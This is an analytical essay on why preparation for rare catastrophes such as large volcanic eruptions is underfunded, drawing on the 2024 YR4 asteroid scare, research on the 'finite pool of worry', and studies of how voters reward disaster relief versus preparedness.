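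Preparation for the largest eruptions is not well funded, even though volcanoes receive news coverage. One reason is that journalists report eruptions that have happened, not the probability of future ones, and none of the 102 eruptions in the data was of magnitude 7. The relief money that follows this coverage does not pay for food stores to prepare for a much larger eruption.

Relief does not depend on coverage alone. The United States responded to droughts slightly more often than to eruptions, probably because the droughts were far more destructive, killing an average of 18,657 people each, compared with 853 for eruptions.

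*Not all deaths are equal* points out that gradual disasters also leave the most time for prevention. This could matter after a magnitude 7 eruption, because the explosion would be sudden but a famine might develop over the following year. If past coverage is a guide, journalists everywhere would report the explosion but might cover hunger in distant countries much less. But a worldwide shortage would also raise food prices at home, so it might get more coverage than a local famine.

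### An asteroid whose odds made headlines

Occasionally a probability becomes news. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) uses interviews and emails to reconstruct what happened next. The odds below are NASA's, except the first, which three monitoring centres estimated independently.

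| Date | Estimated chance of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 27 January | 1% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 20 February | Below 1% |

The odds rose during these weeks because astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid would be in 2032, and Earth remained among the possible positions. The asteroid's path did not change. Suppose the possible positions are equally likely and form a line 1.27 million kilometres long. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so if it lies on that line, the chance of an impact is 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance is 3 per cent. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero.

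NASA's specialists expected this pattern. In mid-January, one of them estimated a 70 per cent chance that the odds of an impact would pass 1 per cent, and NASA limited its public statements because it expected the danger to disappear. But the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had agreed to warn the United Nations if the odds reached 1 per cent. On 29 January, the network issued its first warning outside an exercise.

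Over the next four weeks, astronomers and space agencies answered questions for more than 75 news reports, and NASA's posts about the asteroid on X each received hundreds of thousands of views. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, it was briefly the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years.

This attention depended on more than the odds. If the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption is 1 in 6 per century, the chance of one before the same day in December 2032 was about 1.4 per cent. That was slightly higher than the asteroid's odds when the network issued its warning, and the eruption could affect harvests worldwide. But nobody could say which volcano would erupt or when, and the estimate would be almost the same the following week. The asteroid had a name, a date and a list of places it might hit, and its odds changed every few days, which gave journalists something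 new to report each time.

A smaller danger, that the asteroid might hit the Moon, lasted longer. When the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, astronomers' last estimate of the chance was 4.3 per cent. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the James Webb Space Telescope observations that ended the uncertainty. After observations on 18 and 26 February 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the asteroid would miss the Moon by about 21,200 kilometres.

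### Telescope time and budgets

Attention to 2024 YR4 quickly brought in extra telescope time. By the January warning, the asteroid was so faint that only larger telescopes could still provide useful measurements, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). Universe Today's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Was Earth's First Real-Life Defense Test* reports that growing interest led some of the world's most powerful observatories to provide time that their directors hold in reserve.

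News coverage cannot have been the only cause, because some of this help came before the public warning. Borzych records that an astronomer asked on 19 January for time on the Very Large Telescope in Chile and received data two days later. Astronomers were also discussing using the Webb telescope in mid-January. They were responding to the asteroid's calculated odds of impact, which their own monitoring systems had flagged.

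The scare over asteroid 2024 YR4 has had no visible effect on budgets. The Star's editorial *Can the world relax about killer asteroids now?* (2025) used it to call for faster asteroid searches and more deflection tests. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* reported that the Trump administration was threatening deep cuts to NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency was also under pressure. NASA's 2026 request for planetary defence was less than 3 per cent above the 2024 figure. NASA still expected spending to fall steeply after the launch of a telescope that it was already building before astronomers discovered 2024 YR4.

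The asteroid scare may have protected planetary defence from cuts, but nobody can tell from one case, because there is no comparable year without a scare. Eisensee and Strömberg solved this problem for disaster relief by comparing thousands of disasters.

Borzych expects NASA's new space telescope and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys, and some will briefly seem likely to hit Earth. Journalists may lose interest as these alarms become routine. Eisensee and Strömberg found no such fatigue over a few days. Networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had just covered one of the same type on another continent. But those disasters had killed or harmed people, whereas almost all the asteroids will miss Earth.

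## Whether concern about one danger crowds out another

The Olympics pushed disasters off American television because an evening broadcast has a fixed length. Climate change might similarly crowd out rarer hazards such as volcanoes. Maruichi and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that climate change has dominated discussion of disasters in the Pacific. But climate change can have this effect only if people, newspapers or governments have a limited capacity for dealing with dangers, and both hazards compete for the same part of it.

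### Theories of limited attention

The economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). The "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A serious problem exists and may alarm some experts, but most people ignore it. Conditions are often worse now than when the public later takes an interest.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. Recent examples from Simonpoli (2023) include the murder of George Floyd and Russia's bombing of Ukraine.
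3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money or major social change.
4. **Gradual decline.** People become discouraged or bored, and often another problem has just entered stage 2.
5. **Post-problem.** Interest settles at a low level with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes set up earlier usually survive.

"Up and Down with Ecology" describes a five-stage cycle of public attention in which other problems start to compete only at stage 4, when interest is already declining. The public can therefore lose interest in a problem simply because solving it looks expensive. Magnitude 7 eruptions are still in stage 1, before a problem attracts wide public attention, since none has happened for two centuries.

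The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treat public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for, and argue that every public arena has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has only so many pages, for example, and a legislative committee only so many days for hearings. Journalists report on hearings, and legislators hold hearings about what is in the news, so a problem that gains attention in one arena tends to gain it in others. According to a summary by Geels and Penna, quoted in *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive, and most remain on the margins.

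The political scientist John Kingdon (1984) argued that policy can change during short "policy windows", when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready and the politics are favourable. Legislators can deal with only a few such proposals at once, but Kingdon noticed that success on one issue can help similar ones. The 2022 American law that defined global catastrophic risk may be an example, since Congress passed it during the COVID-19 pandemic but did not limit it to pandemics.

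The "finite pool of worry" is the idea that as people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events, and Weber applied this to risk. Some early evidence came from farmers in Argentina, among whom greater concern about climate change went with less concern about politics (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025, *Beyond the finite pool of worry*).

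### Worry, time and space

Committee time is limited, so an hour spent on pandemics can't be spent on volcanoes. Worry may work differently. Fear of one danger could leave a person with less emotional energy for others, or it could make them more anxious about all of them. Evidence that news coverage is limited is therefore little help in judging whether worry is limited too.

Amounts and shares are also easy to confuse. Suppose people post twice as much as usual during a war, and all the extra posts are about the war. Every other topic then loses half its share of the posts, although nobody has written less about it.

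### COVID-19 as a test

The pandemic was a natural experiment because it frightened people suddenly and for reasons unrelated to their views on the climate. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into Britain's lockdown.

Their beliefs hardly changed. Answers did not differ reliably on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People were slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Evensen and colleagues then asked which was the bigger threat to the future.

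| Threat to the future of | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The UK | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

The two surveys are good evidence that the pandemic did not change people's judgement of climate change, but weaker evidence about worry. Someone can think a danger is serious without feeling anxious about it, and a question about "the future" may favour climate change over a disease that people expect to pass. Climate protests and Australian wildfires between the surveys could also have offset a fall in concern, though people who had heard of these events changed their views no differently from others.

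Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also counted words in about 124 million tweets from the UK, and the share containing "climate" dropped from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Extra tweets about the pandemic cannot easily explain the drop. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.5 per cent of the total, and adding that many would have lowered the climate share only to 0.143 per cent. Pandemic tweets would have had to make up more than half of the total to lower it to 0.064 per cent.

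The drop may partly reflect an unusually high starting point. Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019 sent web searches for climate change to their highest level in years, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). But even the lowest month before the pandemic had more climate tweets than any month from March to August 2020.

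In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. Their 2020 poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, describes a dataset of about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, mostly from December 2019 to August 2020. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. Attention to terrorism also fell, while attention to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic directly affected, rose.

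The survey effects were small. In the tables accompanying an early version of the paper, a hundredfold rise in daily cases was associated with an increase in climate worry of well under a tenth of a point and a similarly small fall in how much people thought about the climate. The poster's conclusion that "worry begets worry" therefore overstates the effect of rising case numbers.

Differences between people were much larger. Among 5,059 Americans, those who worried more about COVID-19 also worried much more about climate change and somewhat more about the economy, but no more about illegal immigration. A generally anxious temperament would probably have raised worry about all three. A person's worries about COVID-19 and climate change also tended to rise together over time, which stable differences in temperament cannot explain.

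Other studies also found that attention to climate change fell much more than concern about it, with some exceptions. Spisak, State and colleagues, in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, measured an 80 per cent drop in shares of climate links on Facebook in the United States. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, found a small decrease in concern among a Norwegian panel of 7,998 people, while another team found increases in several European countries. If people have a limited capacity for worry, the largest health crisis in a century still reduced their concern about climate change very little.

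### Recessions and wars

Economic trouble seems to reduce concern. *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (Climate Policy, 2020) covers more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries from 2008 to 2017, and reports that rising unemployment can cause strong short-term falls in climate concern. It attributes this to the finite pool of worry, but people who fear for their jobs may also dislike costly climate policies and come to doubt that the problem is real. After the 2008 recession, some of the fall in British concern took the form of doubt about whether climate change was happening or was serious.

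War is a harsher test of whether one worry crowds out another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 per cent were highly worried about weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those it had affected least. If people had a finite pool of worry, those most affected by the war should have worried less about the weather. But the survey took place only once, so the result may reflect anxious people giving high answers to both questions. The weather question also covered the next three years, and bad weather in that time would frighten anyone whose home or power supply the war had damaged.

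A new war can still take attention from other subjects. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, studied 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky before and after the war between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In the war's first three months, the share of the average user's reposts that were about the war rose by 2.2 percentage points, while the share about other politics fell by 3.9. The war cannot account for the whole fall, because the share of non-political posts also rose, by 1.5 points.

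The conflict between Israel and the Palestinians gained slightly, by 0.3 points. Users who reposted more about it also tended to repost more about the new war. Related subjects can therefore gain attention together, as the economy and the pandemic did, while unrelated ones lose it. Users also often increased their total activity, so a topic could lose share without losing reposts.

### An experiment with headlines

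In all these cases, other things changed along with the new danger. An experiment avoids this problem by giving only some people extra information and comparing them with the rest. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, testing the complaint that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while a control group read none. The headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and did not lower ratings of its ability to cause present harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42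 on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline significant after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants rated each harm separately after a single set of headlines, so the experiments do not show what years of coverage would do, or which harm people would want a government to tackle first.

### Concern and priority

People can stay worried about a problem while wanting the government to deal with something else first. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, compare American polls from 2007 to 2024. About 60 per cent of adults worried about climate change, but only 35 per cent called it a top priority, compared with 75 per cent for the economy. Climate change usually lost priority in years when the economy gained it (the correlation between the yearly changes was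 –0.77).

People could name more than one top priority, and the two averages add up to 110 per cent, so arithmetic does not force this result. But there are at most 17 yearly changes, and a recession could move both figures even if there were no limit on how much people can care about.

Yoon and Yang offer an explanation that needs no pool of worry. People notice rising prices themselves, whatever their politics, but learn about climate change largely from others, often from members of their own party. Concern about the climate can then become very high in one group and stay low in the other. In their model, the probability that society puts climate change first is

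P = 1/(1 + e^((E − C)/σ)),

where *C* and *E* are the shares of people concerned about the climate and the economy, and σ sets how much a gap between them matters. Suppose 95 per cent of one party and 25 per cent of the other worry about the climate, an average of 60 per cent, while 70 per cent of both worry about the economy. With σ at 0.1, the climate comes first with a probability of only 27 per cent, although most people are concerned about it.

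The model assumes that the two issues conflict, so it cannot show that they do. It may still help explain why concern about eruptions stays low. In the model, people who learn mainly from others can keep ignoring a growing danger because nobody around them seems worried. That could happen with volcanoes even if nobody were concerned about climate change.

### Climate change and rarer hazards

The evidence mostly suggests that public concern about one danger does not crowd out concern about another. Researchers have tested whether a sudden crisis reduces concern about climate change, but there seems to be no good test of whether concern about climate change reduces concern about eruptions or asteroids. Such an effect would be hard to detect if few people worry about those hazards to begin with.

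Topics do compete for news coverage, but climate change has more often lost out. It also takes up less space than its prominence suggests. Only about 0.15 per cent of British tweets in 2019 were about the climate, so removing them would have freed little space for other topics. Competition may be stronger in science journalism, which has far less space to fill, but nobody seems to have measured it. Volcanoes may even gain attention from interest in the climate, since a large eruption would change it. The Italian report on *Nature*'s eruption study, for example, had "climate chaos" in its headline.

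The claim is hardest to assess for budgets, because no single official divides a common fund between climate and volcanoes. Annual grants for climate projects are about 3,600 times the budget of the US Volcano Hazards Program, so diverting a tiny share would transform volcano monitoring. But private climate investors would be unlikely to fund a volcano observatory instead, since it earns nothing. The volcano programme competes most directly with the earthquake and landslide programmes, which share its part of the Geological Survey's budget. Some climate money also helps volcanologists, who share satellites with climate researchers.

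Legislators' time may be scarcer than money, since a small programme needs someone to argue for it each year. Pandemic budgets rose after COVID-19, so a crisis can attract money for its own hazard, but this does not show whether other hazards lost any. To test whether climate change draws money away from volcanoes, researchers would need a sudden rise in climate spending or legislation that had nothing to do with volcanoes. They could then check whether volcano budgets fell behind those of similar programmes that do not compete with climate change. The result would be hard to interpret, because volcano budgets are so small that a single eruption or new observatory can change them more than competition from climate change probably would.

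## What voters reward and what politicians think they reward

A politician who argues for preparedness asks taxpayers to pay now for a benefit they may never notice. When a flood wall works, nobody can see the damage it prevented. The benefit may also come after the politician has left office. At the flood rate of the typical county in Gallagher's insurance data, the chance of at least one flood in a four-year term is about 52 per cent. For a magnitude 7 eruption anywhere in the world, the chance is about 0.7 per cent, so a president who prepared for one would almost certainly leave office before it happened.

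Relief avoids these problems because it follows a disaster everyone has heard of and often goes to people who know they have received it. A politician who wants to be re-elected might therefore prefer relief even if preparedness would save more. Political scientists disagree about how responsible voters are for this.

### Disaster spending and presidential elections

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For each county, they added up both kinds of spending in the three years before an election, along with the damage from floods, storms, earthquakes and fires. Their equation was essentially

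V = county + year + β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V₀.

V is the share of the county's vote that went to the president's party, and V₀ is that party's share at the previous election. D, R and P are damage, relief and preparedness, each measured as the logarithm of one plus the dollars per person. The county term is the party's usual support in that county, and the year term covers anything that affected the vote nationwide, such as the economy. β₂ and β₃ therefore show whether the party did better in a county when spending there was higher than usual.

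When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. The same rise in preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Given the margin of error, that gain could be at most about 0.1 points, so imprecise data cannot explain the difference.

The results change when spending is split by recipient. The table shows the estimated effect of raising spending from $1 to $10 per person, calculated from Healy and Malhotra's coefficients.

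| Type of spending | Change in vote share (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris | –0.1 | –0.6 to 0.4 |
| Preparedness for shared needs, such as flood control | –0.2 | –0.5 to 0.1 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | –0.2 | –1.9 to 1.5 |

Voters apparently rewarded relief payments to individuals rather than relief in general. Relief for a whole community earned the president's party no more votes than preparedness spending did. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so these elections cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness payments to individuals, such as grants to strengthen their homes.

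Healy and Malhotra also tested other explanations. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than longer ones, which suggests that voters were not simply crediting the wrong president. But even after a flood wall is finished, it may be years before a flood shows its value. Large projects also earned no more votes than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard about the spending.

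### How $1 of preparedness saves $15

Healy and Malhotra used the same data to estimate the value of preparedness. They found that spending 1 per cent more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each additional dollar saved an estimated $7.37.

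Flood defences keep working after that, though they wear out. Healy and Malhotra assumed annual wear of 6 per cent and an annual discount rate of 4 per cent. On that basis, the $7.37 is worth about $5 at the time of spending, and each later four-year cycle adds about a third less than the one before, for a total of about $15.

The margin of error on the 0.105 per cent alone gives a range of about $3 to $27 for the return. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the return on each extra dollar is probably lower. Even a much lower return would justify more spending on floods and storms, but the estimate doesn't measure the return on preparing for eruptions or asteroids.

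### From votes to preferences

Healy and Malhotra's election results do not establish their conclusion that voters "seem interested only in the cure". To reward preparedness, a voter has to hear about it, believe that the president deserves the credit and care enough to change their vote. If only one voter in 500 heard that a president had prepared well, the president would gain just 0.12 percentage points even if 60 per cent of those voters switched. Healy and Malhotra could easily have missed a gain that small.

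Comparing counties also misses any reward that voters nationwide give for a national programme, because the year term absorbs it. This matters little for a local levee, but it matters more for a telescope that finds asteroids, which protects every county equally.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. They used "prevention" to mean all spending before a disaster. In 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, 20 per cent wanted the reverse, and 11 per cent gave another answer. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

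When respondents did not have to choose between prevention and relief, they wanted more spending on both. Warned that much higher spending might require a tax increase, they rated prevention at 0.72 and relief at 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 means no change and 1 means much more spending. Before the survey mentioned the distinction, 30 per cent had written about prevention in their own words and 33 per cent about relief, so many people evidently think of prevention without a prompt.

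The 2021 survey also tested a harder trade-off. Respondents imagined a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to increase spending, or kept spending the same to avoid those tax rises and cuts. They rated how likely they were to vote for the governor, from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

| Governor's record | Prevention | Relief |
|---|---|---|
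| Increased spending | 0.569 | 0.483 |
| Did not increase spending | 0.439 | 0.446 |
| Benefit of increasing it | 0.130 | 0.037 |

After controlling for whether respondents had previously imagined voting for the governor, Gilens and colleagues estimated that the benefit from prevention was 3.3 times the benefit from relief. This is good evidence that voters would not punish a politician for preparing, but weaker evidence about real elections, where few people know a governor's record on flood defences. The governor questions also seem to have followed a long list of arguments for each kind of spending, including the claim that $1 of prevention saves $15.

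### Ballot measures

People may say in a survey that they support preparedness but vote against it when it costs them money. To check this, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures on disaster preparedness from 1990 to 2022. Voters approved 9 of the 11 (82 per cent) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75 per cent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73 per cent, so the evidence shows only that preparedness measures were about as popular as others.

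Some of the 11 also fit the category poorly. A Louisiana measure let the state use its savings to cover the costs of declared disasters, which is closer to relief. A Missouri measure created a reserve for both disasters and shortfalls in tax revenue.

The clearest case is California's Proposition 1E, a 2006 measure to borrow about $4 billion for flood control. A poll two weeks before the election found 59.6 per cent support among people with an opinion, and the measure passed with 64.3 per cent of the vote. Gilens and colleagues take this as a sign that survey answers predict real votes, although it was the only one of the measures for which they found a statewide poll.

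Healy and Malhotra interpret the same vote differently. Experts had called the danger a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but California took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The official argument for the measure mentioned Katrina. Yet the measure also won 67 per cent of the vote in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. Voters were therefore willing to pay for other people's safety, at least once a disaster had shown them the danger.

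That willingness may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The figures exaggerate the fall because the first question allowed two answers. Some repairs had also presumably been made by then.

### Dividing $100 million

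Support for preparedness was much weaker when the survey question was different. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between "preparing for disasters" and "providing disaster relief". Among those who received no extra information, the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparing. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3 per cent of the combined total.

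Bechtel and Mannino stress that the public's preferred share for preparedness was reliably below half, and they try to explain why people oppose it. Gilens and colleagues see the same answers as evidence of support, since the preferred share was far above the actual one. The second reading is more relevant to budgets, because a government that followed the median respondent would spend many times more on preparedness.

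But the result is hard to reconcile with the 69 per cent who put prevention first. If most people preferred prevention, the median respondent should have given it more than half of the money. The wording may explain part of the difference, because "preventing" a disaster implies success and "preparing" for one does not. People may also put prevention first in principle but hesitate to leave too little money for victims.

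Bechtel and Mannino found that experience of disasters did not reliably predict support for preparedness, whether they measured it by respondents' own accounts of the past ten years or by county records of injuries and damage. This seems to conflict with Gallagher's finding that floods lead people to buy insurance. But that effect shrank over nine years, so a measure covering a decade could miss a short-lived reaction. People may also protect their own homes after a flood without changing their views on public spending.

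Information had a clearer effect. Some respondents read that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they gave preparedness $5.25 million more than the $44.4 million other respondents gave it. The increase is modest for such a striking claim, and it raised the average to only about half of the budget.

Bechtel and Mannino also asked about a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage in a flood, and varied its cost. Support was 62.9 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million, and only 4.8 points higher when it cost $2 million. As in the studies of scope insensitivity, people responded only weakly to the numbers. So a majority would support many worthwhile projects, but might also support some poor ones.

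### What legislators believe

If voters support preparedness, politicians may be neglecting it because they misjudge voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and both legislators and the public were open to spending more on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues, people who saw figures for their own state wanted about six times the current spending on both preparedness and relief.

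Legislators, however, typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study. Anderson and colleagues also found that legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' preferences on preparedness than on relief. Correcting legislators' beliefs about public opinion might therefore not be enough, since they also give less weight to voters' views on preparedness.

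Politicians' beliefs about voters seem to matter. Gilens and colleagues cite a study of local politicians in Canada in which those who thought voters looked beyond the short term were more willing to support long-term investment. This is only a correlation, and politicians who favour such investment may prefer to believe that voters agree with them.

Legislators can also misjudge what voters want and still know what wins votes. If Healy and Malhotra's results still hold, a president who spends more on preparedness should expect no electoral reward, whatever people say in surveys. Politicians who expect no reward have little reason to publicise their preparations, so voters do not hear about the preparations and cannot reward them.

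Short, who co-wrote the prevention surveys, nevertheless tells officials they are wrong to fear voters. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. Many proposals would not meet all three conditions.

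### Why support may not become votes

The simplest explanation for the mismatch between the surveys and the elections is that voters rarely hear about preparedness. *Prevention or relief?* (2026) removed this difference in awareness by giving each participant a description of either prevention or relief for a fictional town facing a flood. Support for relief was no higher than support for prevention, and participants favoured prevention when the residents were uncooperative. Kim's poster *Prevention or Relief?*, on what appears to be an earlier version of the experiment with 397 participants, also reported no preference for relief, even though each policy would cost taxpayers about $100 on average.

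In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities between $500,000 and $1 million each for preparedness. It involved local businesses and leaders, which made the work more visible. Between 1996 and 2000, the president's party did 1.9 per cent better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways they could not measure.

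But lack of information cannot easily explain why the president's party gained nothing from work such as clearing debris, which follows a disaster that is already in the news. Voters may have credited local officials, or may respond mainly to money they receive themselves. Some may not regard preparedness as the government's job. Wehde and Nowlin, in *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government*, found that residents of the US South Atlantic and Gulf coasts assigned governments only limited responsibility for hurricane preparedness.

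Distrust is another possible reason. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) summarises a model by Gailmard and Patty in which corrupt politicians profit from prevention projects, and voters know less than politicians about whether a project is needed. Suppose half of politicians are corrupt and always build a dam, while honest ones build it only when it is needed, which is one time in five. Out of 100 politicians, 50 corrupt and 10 honest ones will build, so a voter who sees a dam being built should think there is only a one in six chance that the politician is honest. Voters could then reasonably punish prevention, even if they value dams that are needed.

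Hartmann tested voters' expectations in southern Malawi, where severe floods occur almost every year. In six rounds, people chose between two imaginary parliamentary candidates with different records on preparedness and relief. They rewarded efforts at relief more than efforts at preparedness, but valued the two about equally when both worked. They also became more willing to reward preparedness after repeatedly seeing it succeed. Hartmann concludes that voters doubted preparedness would work, but found no evidence that corruption was the reason for their doubt.

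The American evidence on distrust is mixed. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes laboratory research on how people lose trust in leaders who can benefit personally from the policies they support. Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* found that only 34 per cent of voters in July 2026 were confident in the federal government's ability to respond to a disaster. But low confidence in the government's response gives voters no reason to prefer relief over prevention. Respondents to the prevention surveys did not find the risk of corruption an especially good argument for relief either.

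The remaining possibility is that people mean what they say in surveys but do not vote on it. Someone can prefer preparedness to relief and still choose a president because of the economy, much as many Americans worry about climate change without calling it a top priority. Preparedness can win referendums without winning votes for presidents because a referendum lets people vote on one policy by itself, while a presidential candidate has positions on hundreds. This difference may matter as much as lack of information.

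### Hazards that occur once in centuries

All of this evidence comes from relatively frequent disasters. In 95 per cent of Healy and Malhotra's observations, the county had at least one event that caused $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before an election. Gilens and colleagues studied only weather and disease. In 2023, they found nearly the same support for prevention whether they asked about natural or public health disasters, so their findings probably apply to pandemics as well as storms.

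Support for preparing for eruptions could be weaker. One of the more persuasive arguments for prevention in the 2021 survey was that severe disasters are very likely to happen again soon in the United States, which is not true of a magnitude 7 eruption. Respondents were unimpressed by the argument that urgent needs should come before spending that will not help for many years, but that argument would be more persuasive when the hazard is so rare.

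Distrust may also be harder to overcome when a hazard is very rare. Hartmann points out that doubts about whether prevention will ever be useful should matter less where disasters are frequent. When they are rare, voters cannot learn from repeated success or easily tell a necessary programme from a wasteful one. They may also overestimate the cost of prevention. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) describes an experiment in which people believed that costlier disasters also cost more to prevent. Someone who hears that an eruption could do trillions of dollars of damage may assume that any useful preparation would be unaffordable.

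The US Volcano Hazards Program costs about 11 cents per American per year. Most voters would not notice if that doubled, so a politician would risk little and gain little by supporting the increase. Such budgets depend more on officials, committees and the few people who follow the subject than on the general public.

Electoral incentives therefore explain the difference between asteroid and volcano funding poorly. A catastrophic asteroid impact or eruption is very unlikely during any politician's term, and neither programme sends money to voters. Volcano monitoring even has an advantage, because it protects particular American towns from smaller eruptions that residents may have seen. The difference more likely comes from the institutions responsible for each hazard and what they can do about it.

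## Why asteroid defence is better funded than preparation for large eruptions

NASA received $3.7 million for asteroid searches in 2009 and $157 million for all its asteroid work in 2019, though the argument for the work had hardly changed. Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that everyone already knew in 2005 that a large impact would be a disaster. Volcanologists in the United States also had a national plan by 2005, and later a law to back it, but their budget never grew in this way.

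### A comet and a target

According to NASA, the House science committee first asked the agency to study the danger from asteroids in 1991, when the committee was led by George Brown, a congressman with a physics degree and a personal interest in the subject. The committee reasoned that an impact was extremely unlikely but would have such large consequences that it was prudent to prepare, according to NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008). It also believed that the technology to find asteroids and prevent a collision already existed.

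In 1992 NASA proposed a network of six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run, but nobody built it. In July 1994 the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. The House committee amended a NASA bill to require a plan for cataloguing, within ten years, every asteroid and comet over 1 kilometre wide that crosses Earth's orbit. The following month NASA appointed a committee to write the plan, chaired by Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers.

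The search programme began in 1998. Landis, Johnson and Fast recount in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that it could not afford new telescopes, so astronomers refurbished old ones that had little other use. This gave the observatories work. Congress could measure progress against the programme's goal of finding 90 per cent of the 1-kilometre objects within a decade. Astronomers reached that goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

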